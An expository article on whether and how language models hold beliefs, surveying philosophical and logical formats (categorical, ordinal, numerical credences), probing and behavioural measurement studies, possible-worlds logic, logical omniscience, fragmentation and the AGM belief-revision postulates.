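# Categorical, ordinal and numerical representations of belief in language models, and how to measure them

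## What it means to say that a language model believes something

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who build, study or use them often describe them as having beliefs, saying for example that a model "thinks" Canberra is the capital of Australia or is "90% sure" of a diagnosis. Some of these descriptions matter. For instance, whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake depends on what the model believed when it answered. Philosophers, logicians and statisticians developed several formal theories of belief for people and idealised agents, and researchers now apply these theories to language models.

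The theories differ over the format of belief. A model's belief about whether the bakery on the corner is open today can illustrate each format. In the categorical format, the model believes that the bakery is open, disbelieves it or is undecided. In the ordinal format, the model ranks the bakery's being open as more or less plausible than its being closed, but not by how much. In the numerical format, the model has a credence that the bakery is open, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as 0.8. In every format, the object of belief is a proposition, which is what a statement says. A proposition is true or false, and different sentences can express it. Each format has its own rule for revising beliefs and its own test for inconsistency, so the same answers can pass one test and fail another.

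All of this assumes that a model has beliefs, or something close enough to them, and that its answers are evidence of them. Both assumptions are disputed.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its input is the prompt. In a chatbot the prompt holds more than the user's question: it usually opens with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, and it includes the conversation so far. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a long series of layers, where a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. From the final vector it computes a score $x_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

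$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates this with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may give "David", and the second, with "David" now part of the input, may give "Fincher".

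The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, a setting outside the trained network that changes the probabilities of a model's answers without changing anything the model learned in training. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25 when someone asks whether the bakery is open. At temperature 0.5 the same scores produce 0.9 and 0.1, and at temperature 2 they produce about 0.63 and 0.37. Another such setting, top-p sampling, restricts sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With $p$ at 0.7 and the temperature at 1, only "Yes" remains, so the model answers "Yes" every time.

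A deployed model is the model as its users reach it, with its system prompt, settings and tools. Users normally see little besides sampled text. Providers usually withhold the weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the activations (the vectors computed as the model runs), and often the system prompt and sampling settings too. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that some systems switch between a standard model and a reasoning model within one conversation, so users may not even know which model is answering. A user can repeat the question in fresh conversations and count the answers, reword it, ask for a number, or ask for a decision that depends on the claim. Any conclusion about belief must then be inferred from text produced under settings the user may not know.

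### Carrying information and having beliefs

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues against quickly concluding that models have beliefs from the claim that they know, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. Knowing something involves believing it, but a model might only carry information without knowing anything. A person can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

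Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the name "bibliotechnism" for a related view, that models are cultural technologies like printing presses, which pass on content without creating any. One objection is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new text may inherit its meaning from the human text it is based on, but they argue that novel reference by models poses a separate challenge to the view.

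Hofweber and colleagues set that debate aside and grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but they worry that this is not enough for belief. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a state that isn't held to that standard is not a belief. For example, someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine that they are without any error, but if they believed it, the belief would be defective simply because it is false.

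A pre-trained model has been trained only to predict how text continues, so its internal states work correctly if they help it match the probabilities in the training text. An accurate internal representation of the world may well help with that, but if a simpler, false representation matched the text better, the false one would be working correctly. On this argument, none of these states is a belief, even if they contain much truth, because the standard for them is fit to the data.

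Most people never talk to a model of that kind, because developers go on to fine-tune their models, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate outputs and the developers adjust the weights towards what the raters prefer. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the purpose of the model's internal states, and those states can become beliefs. They think this could also happen if developers connected a model to the world through something like a camera, or trained it on text they chose for being true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, because the argument depends on what the states are supposed to do.

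Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in their argument. Raters reward what they take to be true, so fine-tuning may set agreement with the raters, rather than truth, as the model's standard. Hofweber and colleagues add that a similar doubt applies to human perception, which arguably connects people only to how things appear. Taken far enough, the objection may therefore rule out human belief as well. A second weakness is that raters also reward helpfulness, brevity and elegance, and the paper leaves open exactly what it takes for truth to become the standard.

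*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) raises a deeper problem. It addresses the cruder claim that a model cannot know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, since they already allow that a pre-trained model may contain a true picture of the world. But the comparison also challenges their premise that the target of the process that shapes a system sets the standard of correctness for its states. On that premise, the standard for human beliefs would seem to be reproductive success. If the standard is truth anyway, they need to explain why the same could not hold for the states of a pre-trained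 model.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a norm, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. A fine-tuned model is hard to place in either category, because its developers trained it first on internet text, which constantly contradicts itself, and then for truthfulness. When such a model gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing as a believer or succeeding as a model of inconsistent text, and a tester cannot tell which from the answers alone. Hofweber and colleagues think that only training data of controlled consistency could settle this. They also limit their account to what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in answers to questions, so it does not cover a model that answers contrary to what it believes.

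### Four conditions on an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what properties an internal state of a model must have for it to be useful to call it a belief. They look inside the model because they consider its behaviour weak evidence. An experimenter can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a model cannot collect the dollar and may not want it. However, whoever runs the model can read all of its activations. They therefore suppose that researchers have found a candidate state and a way to decode it, typically a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from activations), and they propose four conditions, each of which can be met to a degree.

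*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. There is little point in attributing beliefs to a model if true beliefs do not help explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe that failed this requirement. It classified common facts with over 80% accuracy as long as the sentences contained no negations. When sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were included, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing achieves. The probe had picked up some feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Any test set of settled facts carries the same risk, because a probe that tracks "true and easy to verify online" would score as well on it as one that tracks "true".

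*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together, and that the decoding also work for combinations such as "A and B". It fails if a model is decoded as believing that the cup is to the right of the dog but disbelieving that the dog is to the left of the cup. The standard for coherence depends on the format. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that categorical beliefs be logically consistent, or nearly so, and that credences satisfy the axioms of probability. The standard for accuracy also depends on the format. Categorical beliefs should mostly be true, whereas credences should do well on a scoring rule that rewards high numbers for truths and low numbers for falsehoods.

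A state meets the *uniformity* condition if one way of decoding it works across subjects. The condition fails if the decoding works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence of such failures. In one study, the direction in activation space that marked truth seemed to differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. They regard this condition as pragmatic. A model could track truth in a piecemeal way that no one can decode in general. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but there would be no single belief-like state to measure.

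The last condition, *use*, requires the state to help determine what the model writes. Suppose a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classifies the statement as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If such interventions don't change its advice, the probe has found information that the model carries but does not act on.

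A user of a deployed model can test its answers for rough counterparts of accuracy and coherence. Testing the full standard requires access to the model's activations, because Herrmann and Levinstein test the use requirement by intervening on the activations, and uniformity is a claim about how the activations encode truth.

### Three claims about credences

Keeling and Street consider only the numerical format, and they divide the dispute into three questions, about meaning, existence and method.

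Keeling and Street hold that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They argue that these attributions are not shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about film directors and chemistry, which are not claims about which token comes next. They also argue that researchers mean more than useful numbers that one can extract from a model, and they cite the researchers' stated aims. Several researchers want models that report their own confidence honestly, and worry about a model that merely imitates a well-calibrated speaker (one whose "80% sure" claims turn out true 80% of the time). That worry makes sense only if there is a real confidence for the report to match.

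They conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that this is unproven. By a credence they mean a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, of the same kind as a human credence but realised in different material. The best argument for such states is that they would explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated environment through text commands and then describing it. Statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Probes that predict truth better than chance provide some further evidence, but less than they seem to, because desires that happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions, and a state that marks claims as true or false need not come in degrees.

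The question of method is where they are most sceptical. Even if models have credences, they argue, the usual measurements may not track them:

- **Stated probability.** A number that the model writes when asked how sure it is comes out of the sampling lottery, and another draw might have given another number.
- **Answer frequency.** The share of repeated, independent calls that give a certain answer depends on temperature and sampling method, as the bakery example showed. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 with no top-p restriction would remove the distortion. They still see no account of why the frequencies should reflect a credence.
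- **Token probability.** The probability of "Yes" belongs to a token, and credences belong to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose a formula that gets from one to the other by way of assenting and dissenting answers. Keeling and Street reject formulas of this type, because they leave out answers such as "probably" and because rewording a question changes the probabilities.

The objection about stated probabilities shows that a single report is noisy, which is also true of people, and asking repeatedly deals with the noise. The objection about settings is more serious for deployed models, since a user who cannot see the temperature cannot correct for it. The most serious problem, at least for someone who thinks of a credence as a hidden cause, is the lack of an explanation for why any of these signals should follow a credence.

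### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

According to interpretationism in philosophy, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, there is no further fact about what the system believes that a measurement could miss.

Interpretationism needs its clause about rationality for two reasons, which Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives in a blog post on the psychology of language models. First, predictability is not enough, because many predictable systems have no beliefs. Second, without some standard for how beliefs, evidence and actions should relate to one another, an interpreter can fit any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard is that the agent believes roughly what it ought to, given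 its information and purposes. The statistician Leonard Savage supplied a stricter one by proving that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising expected utility under some probability measure. Interpretationists can call that measure the agent's belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they collected sixteen outputs: a stated probability, two judgements on five-point scales and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. They assumed that one hidden number per case, the degree of belief, influenced all sixteen outputs, and only in simple ways. For example,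 a higher number had to make the corresponding decision more likely. On new cases, they inferred this number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

This worked well for the most capable models, with predictions ranking pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. When Smolin and Wilder gave the hidden state two dimensions instead of one, prediction did not detectably improve. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of an inference from all the other outputs. These results undercut Herrmann and Levinstein's suspicion that behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs, at least for one-shot decisions about a yes-or-no question. They also answer Keeling and Street's doubts about stated probabilities,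 but only for readers who accept that the purpose of a credence is to predict behaviour. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment does not settle which format beliefs take either. The hidden state is a number because they defined it as one, and they set its scale using the stated probabilities. Good ranking of outputs shows that the model consistently treats some cases as more likely than others, which is weaker than having a particular credence in each. Smolin and Wilder conclude that less capable models have degrees of belief that need not take the form of probabilities.

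The predictive and internal approaches can be combined. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both models' internal representations and their dispositions to act, and argue that the models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

### Who the believer is

Suppose a model tells one user that a bakery is open and another that it is closed. Whether this is a self-contradiction depends on what we count as the believer. Wilder lists the main candidates: the base model, which amounts to its weights; the model together with a system prompt; and the model together with an entire conversation.

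Few people defend the obvious view that the weights are what holds a language model's beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers, as Beckmann and Butlin recount, argues that the model in this sense is an abstract function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across contexts for any single set of beliefs to fit it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one machine handles many conversations at once and one conversation may run on machines in several cities. Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest of these traditional candidates is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

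They base this view on how attention works. While a model processes a conversation, it stores vectors for each token, and later steps use them. They cite a case in which a model that had to rhyme with "grab it" activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the next line, and the stored feature then steered the wording. They use this to argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a stable character that a model adopts and can drop partway through a conversation. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine" and edited the stored vectors without changing the text. The model identified itself as a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten before the edit, and as a language model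 ten times out of ten afterwards. They describe the result as preliminary.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B, their main model, that separated correct from incorrect answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They then replayed a conversation, produced by another system, about the model's own consciousness. Answers to the general questions stayed roughly where they were, but for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the answer formerly on the factual side moved to the other side. A science fiction story clearly framed as a story had a much weaker effect. These results are a problem for Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, since a decoding that works at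 the start of a conversation may be wrong by the end. They also suggest that general knowledge belongs to the model while some other beliefs belong to the conversation.

Smolin and Wilder measured a split of this kind by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and then asking repeatedly for a probability from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Evidence from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict the answers that followed another, though generally less well than evidence from the same piece.

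If a model says that the bakery is open in 70 of 100 fresh conversations, that frequency describes the model with its system prompt. The model may have been moderately confident in each conversation. Or it may have been nearly certain that the bakery was open in about 70 conversations and nearly certain that it was closed in about 30, in which case it didn't have a credence of 0.7 in any single conversation.

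## Belief as a set of possible worlds

Categorical belief has a simple mathematical model. A possible world is one complete way things could be, which fixes the truth of every proposition under discussion. An agent's belief state is the set of worlds that the agent has not ruled out, and the agent believes a proposition if it is true in every world in that set. If $S$ is the set of open worlds and $[\varphi]$ is the set of worlds where $\varphi$ is true, then

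$$\text{the agent believes } \varphi \quad \text{if and only if} \quad S \subseteq [\varphi]$$

The model comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes his basic assumption as the "partition principle", under which any attitude to propositions, such as belief, divides the worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not. A plain set of worlds does not show the agent's reasons or which of the open worlds the agent finds more likely.

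### Two propositions and four worlds

Let $p$ be "the bakery is open" and $q$ be "the bakery's lights are on". If these are the only propositions under discussion, there are four possible worlds:

| World | $p$ | $q$ | if $p$ then $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | true | true | true |
| $w_2$ | true | false | false |
| $w_3$ | false | true | true |
| $w_4$ | false | false | true |

The last column uses the logician's conditional, which is false only when $p$ is true and $q$ is false.

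Suppose a model answers yes to $p$, which rules out $w_3$ and $w_4$. It then answers yes to "if $p$ then $q$", which rules out $w_2$ and leaves only $w_1$. Finally, it answers no to $q$, which rules out $w_1$ as well. In this format, answers are inconsistent when no world fits all of them.

"No" here means that the model believes $q$ is false. "I don't know" means that the set contains some worlds where $q$ is true and some where it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zoe can hear a yard but not see it. The hen in the yard always clucks, so Zoe can rule out the worlds without a hen. The dog, if there is one, never barks, so she is left with one world that has a dog and one that doesn't.

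A tester learns much less from "I don't know" than from a yes or a no. The four bakery worlds form 15 non-empty sets, and in seven of them the model is undecided about both $p$ and $q$. If the set contains only $w_1$ and $w_4$, for example, the model still believes that the lights are on exactly when the bakery is open. To tell these seven sets apart, the tester has to ask about combinations of $p$ and $q$.

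### Learning by removing worlds

An agent learns that $\varphi$ is true by removing every world where $\varphi$ is false:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S \cap [\varphi]$$

For example, if an agent starts with all four worlds, then learns "if $p$ then $q$" and then $p$, only $w_1$ remains. The agent now believes that the lights are on, although it was never told this directly. Learning the two propositions in the opposite order gives the same result. Learning in this way never removes a belief, because a proposition that is true in every world of a set is also true in every world of any subset.

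This fails when the agent learns something that contradicts its beliefs. Suppose the agent with only $w_1$ left learns that the lights are off. It has to remove $w_1$, which leaves its set empty. An agent believes a proposition if no world in its set makes the proposition false, so this agent now believes every proposition, including that the bakery is open, that it is closed, and that Paris is in Germany. Further learning can't help, because removing worlds from an empty set leaves it empty.

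A sensible agent would bring some worlds back. It could restore $w_2$ and give up the belief that the lights are on whenever the bakery is open, or restore $w_4$ and give up the belief that the bakery is open. Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015), in *Revisable Justified Belief*, require an agent to give up any beliefs that imply that the news is false, and then ask how it should do this in general. Choosing between $w_2$ and $w_4$ requires more information than a plain set of worlds contains, such as a plausibility ordering, which can rank one world above the other.

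### Hintikka's logic and beliefs about beliefs

Hintikka's logic has a symbol $B$ for belief, so that $B\varphi$ means "the agent believes $\varphi$". Each world $w$ comes with its own set of worlds, those compatible with what the agent believes in $w$, and $B\varphi$ is true in $w$ if $\varphi$ is true throughout that set. Since $B\varphi$ is itself true or false in each world, the agent can also have beliefs about its own beliefs. The logic does not require beliefs to be true, as a logic of knowledge would. Logicians usually require the set to be non-empty, which excludes inconsistent believers, and they often add two introspection conditions:

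$$B\varphi \rightarrow BB\varphi \qquad\qquad \neg B\varphi \rightarrow B\neg B\varphi$$

Under these conditions, an agent that believes something believes that it believes it, and an agent that lacks a belief believes that it lacks it. Both conditions hold if the set $S$ is the same for every world, because the agent then has the same beliefs in every world it considers possible. Baltag and colleagues adopt more general versions, which also cover the beliefs an agent would have after learning something new.

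The introspection conditions help explain Moore's paradox, which Hintikka discussed. G. E. Moore raised it with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true yet sound absurd. An agent that believed this sentence would believe that it is raining and, by the first introspection condition, believe that it believes this. It would also believe the second half of the sentence, that it does not believe that it is raining. No non-empty set of worlds allows both, so a consistent, introspective agent cannot believe the sentence.

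Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked twelve language models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said such sentences. The models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. However, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. The experiment didn't test whether the models' own beliefs satisfy the introspection conditions, because the questions were about Robin's beliefs. To test that, one would ask a model whether the bakery is open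 and then whether it believes that the bakery is open.

### Logical omniscience

In the possible-worlds format, an agent believes everything that its beliefs entail. If $\varphi$ entails $\psi$, then $\psi$ is true in every world where $\varphi$ is true, so an agent that believes $\varphi$ also believes $\psi$. The same applies to anything that follows from several beliefs together, since all of them are true in every world in the agent's set. The agent also believes every logical truth, because logical truths are true in all worlds. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that the agent believes every logical truth however long it is, and regardless of the agent's memory, reasoning ability or available time.

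Suppose a model answers yes to $p$, yes to "if $p$ then $q$" and "I don't know" to $q$. It has failed to draw a conclusion, but it has not contradicted itself. Its first two answers leave only $w_1$, where $q$ is true, so in this format it already believes $q$. So no set of worlds fits all three answers. Even the empty set doesn't fit, because an agent with an empty set believes every proposition, including $q$.

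Arithmetic errors cause a worse problem. If a model says that 17 × 24 is 398, its answer is true in no possible world, because the product is 408 in all of them. Only the empty set can represent this answer, so the error gets the same representation as the claim that the bakery is both open and closed.

Hintikka's logic was partly a theory of which claims an agent can defend. He replaced consistency with "defensibility". Roughly, a statement is defensible if it could be true in a world whose inhabitants believe every consequence of their beliefs. On this reading, omniscience is an ideal, and an agent that falls short of it is open to criticism. That seems reasonable for a person who would correct the multiplication once someone pointed out the mistake, but it doesn't describe what the person believed before the correction. Hofweber and colleagues raise a further doubt about whether such an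 ideal applies to language models at all.

### Impossible worlds

One repair is to add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. Let $x$ be a world where $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" are true but $q$ is false. A model whose set contains only $x$ believes $p$ and the conditional and disbelieves $q$, but need not believe that Paris is in Germany. In another impossible world, 17 × 24 can equal 398. Hintikka was open to this approach and titled one of his papers "Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated".

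However, if impossible worlds are allowed and every list of sentences counts as a world, a theorist can represent whatever a model said with a set containing one world, where exactly those sentences are true. No answers would then be inconsistent, and a belief state would amount to a list of accepted sentences. A theorist could instead allow only worlds whose impossibility is hard to notice. This rule might allow a world that fits the multiplication error but none that fits the three answers about the bakery. But it would need an independent account of what counts as hard to notice, and for whom.

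*Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* argues that repairs of this kind miss the main problem, which is to find a criterion for measuring what someone knows, and that starting with a logic that implies omniscience and then adjusting it leaves the purpose of the theory unclear. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint on his website. He discusses a chess player who already knew where an opponent's bishop could move but saw the point only after an explanation. The player had all the information but had not put it together. Schwarz argues that impossible worlds describe such failures only superficially, and that explaining them requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information.

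His complaint applies to a model that says in one prompt that the bakery is open and in another that it is not. We could attribute to the model a world where the bakery is both open and not open, and then we would no longer have to call the model inconsistent. But the model would then have both beliefs during both prompts, which would not explain why its answers differed.

### Beliefs in fragments

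Another repair gives the agent several sets of worlds and lets different sets guide it in different situations. David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* gives an example. Lewis used to think that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis did not therefore believe everything. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which never all guided him at once. One contained the belief about the street's direction, another the belief about the railroad's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he came to think that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

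On this account, an agent believes a proposition if it holds throughout at least one fragment. Lewis believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction, because no fragment contained all three. An agent can therefore believe several premises without believing what follows from them together, if the premises come from different fragments. The agent still believes whatever follows from any single premise, because a fragment that contains the premise also contains its consequences. In a postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis recommends similar treatment for inconsistent stories. Everything would be true in an inconsistent story taken as a whole, so he suggests extracting consistent versions from it.

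Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1984 that fragments could explain failures of omniscience, and Elga and Rayo develop this idea in *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). They describe an agent with an "access table", which lists the information available to the agent in each situation where it has to act or answer. In one example, Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when he hears her name, but cannot produce her name when someone asks who lives in 23-H. If we say that Jack believes she lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. In another example, many people who know how to spell "dreamt" still find it hard to say whether any English word ends in "mt", because their knowledge isn't yet available for that purpose.

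Fragments can also explain a contradiction across prompts. Suppose users ask a model whether the bakery is open, and it always answers yes in English and no in French. Each language could activate a different, internally consistent fragment. In Lewis's sense, the model believes that the bakery is open and believes that it is closed, but does not believe that it is both. Lewis also allows a stricter notion, on which a proposition has to hold in every fragment to be believed, so the model has no belief either way.

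If we invented a fragment for every prompt, no two prompts could ever produce contradictory answers. Elga and Rayo discuss this problem for access tables in general. They want the situations in a table to be fine-grained enough to account for as much of the agent's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it. A stable difference between a model's answers in English and in French passes this test, because it predicts answers to questions nobody has asked yet. If the model changes its answer at random when users repeat the same prompt, there is no pattern for an access table to capture, so fragments are a poor explanation for the contradiction.

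A believer whose beliefs divide successfully into fragments can still be criticised for not combining them. Lewis was better off once he had combined his beliefs about the street and the railroad, and a model with a separate belief for each language would also be more useful if it combined them. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, lists how to evaluate the rationality of fragmented believers among the open problems for the approach.

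Dividing beliefs into fragments also only partly solves the problem of logical omniscience, because each fragment is still a set of possible worlds. An agent that thinks 17 × 24 is 398 would need an empty fragment, since that is false in every possible world. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) tries to go further by giving the agent a different set of credences for each kind of choice and letting "obvious" logical information become available in batches as the agent's attention shifts.

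Fragments are unnecessary if each conversation is a separate believer, because a model that outputs "open" in one conversation and "closed" in another is then like two people who disagree.

### A finite list of tested propositions

The last repair is to consider only the propositions that a tester asks about. Epistemic logic already starts from a fixed list of propositions, which in the example about Zoe covers only the hen and the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is an idealisation, because it treats the list as everything the agent could have in mind. A tester needs to assume only that the list covers the questions in the test, and failing to believe theorems that nobody asked about does not count as a fault in the model.

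For the three questions about the bakery, we can check every possible set of answers. Each answer is yes, no or "I don't know", which makes 27 combinations:

- Ten fit a non-empty set of worlds.
- Eleven contain no contradiction, but the model fails to draw a conclusion from its other answers. Yes, yes, "I don't know" is one of them.
- Six are contradictory.

A tester who scores all 17 misfits as inconsistent would confuse contradictions with failures to infer. The tester can separate them by checking whether some possible world makes all the model's definite answers true. If one does, the answers are consistent, even if the model failed to infer something that follows from them.

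Five of the six contradictory combinations include a no to "if $p$ then $q$", and they are contradictory only on the logician's reading of "if". On that reading, denying the conditional means claiming that the bakery is open with its lights off. An ordinary speaker who says no may only mean that an open bakery need not have its lights on. The remaining combination (yes, yes, no) is contradictory on any reading where a true conditional with a true first part must have a true second part.

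*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests models on a statement A, the conditional "if A then B" and the statement B. It avoids the problem by counting a case as a test of entailment only if the model believes both A and the conditional. The test therefore never penalises a model for denying a conditional, but it also misses every contradiction that involves such a denial.

A finite list of worlds also weakens omniscience in arithmetic if the tester treats "17 × 24 is 398" as a basic proposition with no internal structure, because a world on the list can then make it true. But the tester then can't call the model inconsistent for also accepting "17 × 24 is 408" without adding a rule that the two exclude each other. "The bakery is open" and "the bakery is closed" need such a rule too. These rules are part of the test, and a model can be inconsistent under one set of rules and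 consistent under another.

Whether a model's answers count as consistent can depend on whether the tester puts them on one list. If a model answers "the bakery is open" to one prompt and "the bakery is not open" to another, a combined list is inconsistent, but two separate lists are each consistent. Combining the answers is reasonable if the prompts differ only in wording and there is good reason to treat the model as one believer across them. But if the system prompts give different dates, "the bakery is open today" expresses a different proposition in each, so both answers may be true and they should not be combined.

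## Belief as an ordering of possibilities

An agent believes the bakery is open with its lights on, then learns that the lights are off. A plain set of worlds doesn't determine whether the agent should restore $w_2$ (open, lights off) or $w_4$ (closed, lights off). An agent that also ranks the worlds by plausibility can restore whichever of the two it ranks higher.

The leading theory of belief change started from rules about how a belief set (everything an agent believes, and everything those beliefs entail) may change when the agent learns something. Logicians later proved that an agent that follows these rules behaves as if it ranked the possibilities.

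### The AGM postulates

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory in 1985, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. It grew partly out of work on changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). If $K$ is the agent's belief set, the expansion $K+\varphi$ adds $\varphi$ and everything that follows from $K$ and $\varphi$ together, and removes nothing. The revision $K \ast \varphi$ adds $\varphi$ and removes old beliefs where consistency requires it. AGM imposes six basic postulates on revision and two supplementary ones:

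| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \ast \varphi$ is a belief set | The agent believes whatever its new beliefs entail |
| Success | $\varphi \in K \ast \varphi$ | The agent believes what it has just learned |
| Inclusion | $K \ast \varphi \subseteq K+\varphi$ | It believes nothing that doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the news |
| Vacuity | if $\neg\varphi \notin K$, then $K \ast \varphi = K+\varphi$ | If the news doesn't contradict its beliefs, it just adds the news |
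| Consistency | if $\varphi$ is consistent, so is $K \ast \varphi$ | Consistent news leaves it with consistent beliefs |
| Extensionality | if $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are logically equivalent, then $K \ast \varphi = K \ast \psi$ | Only the content of the news matters |
| Superexpansion | $K \ast (\varphi \wedge \psi) \subseteq (K \ast \varphi)+\psi$ | Learning two things at once adds no more than revising by one and then adding the other |
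| Subexpansion | if $\neg\psi \notin K \ast \varphi$, then $(K \ast \varphi)+\psi \subseteq K \ast (\varphi \wedge \psi)$ | It also adds no less, if the two steps don't conflict |

Success means that an agent that learns the bakery is open must believe that it is open, even if it previously thought the bakery was closed. Inclusion limits what else the agent may conclude. If it believes only that an open bakery has its lights on, and learns that the bakery is open, it may conclude that the lights are on but not that there is a queue outside. When the new information contradicts the agent's beliefs, $K+\varphi$ contains every proposition, so Inclusion rules out nothing.

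For Vacuity, suppose an agent believes that the bakery is open, has no view about the lights and learns that they are on. It must add this belief and keep all the others. Logicians often state the second requirement separately, as Preservation:

$$\text{if } \neg\varphi \notin K, \text{ then } K \subseteq K \ast \varphi$$

A model breaks Preservation if the news about the lights makes it unsure whether the bakery is open. Under Consistency, an agent that believed the lights were on and learns that they are off must not end up believing everything, a case that the plain set of worlds could not handle. Extensionality requires "if the bakery is open, its lights are on" and "the bakery is not open with its lights off" to have the same effect, because they are equivalent on the logician's reading of "if".

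The supplementary postulates constrain how an agent revises its beliefs in response to related pieces of news. Suppose an agent that learned only that the lights are off would conclude that the bakery is closed and have no view on whether there is a note on the door. If it learns both that the lights are off and that there is a note, Subexpansion requires it to conclude that the bakery is closed. Superexpansion prevents it from concluding anything that doesn't follow from the note and what it would believe after learning only about the lights. If learning that the lights are off would have convinced it that there was no note, Subexpansion wouldn't apply, and after learning about both it might not conclude that the bakery is closed.

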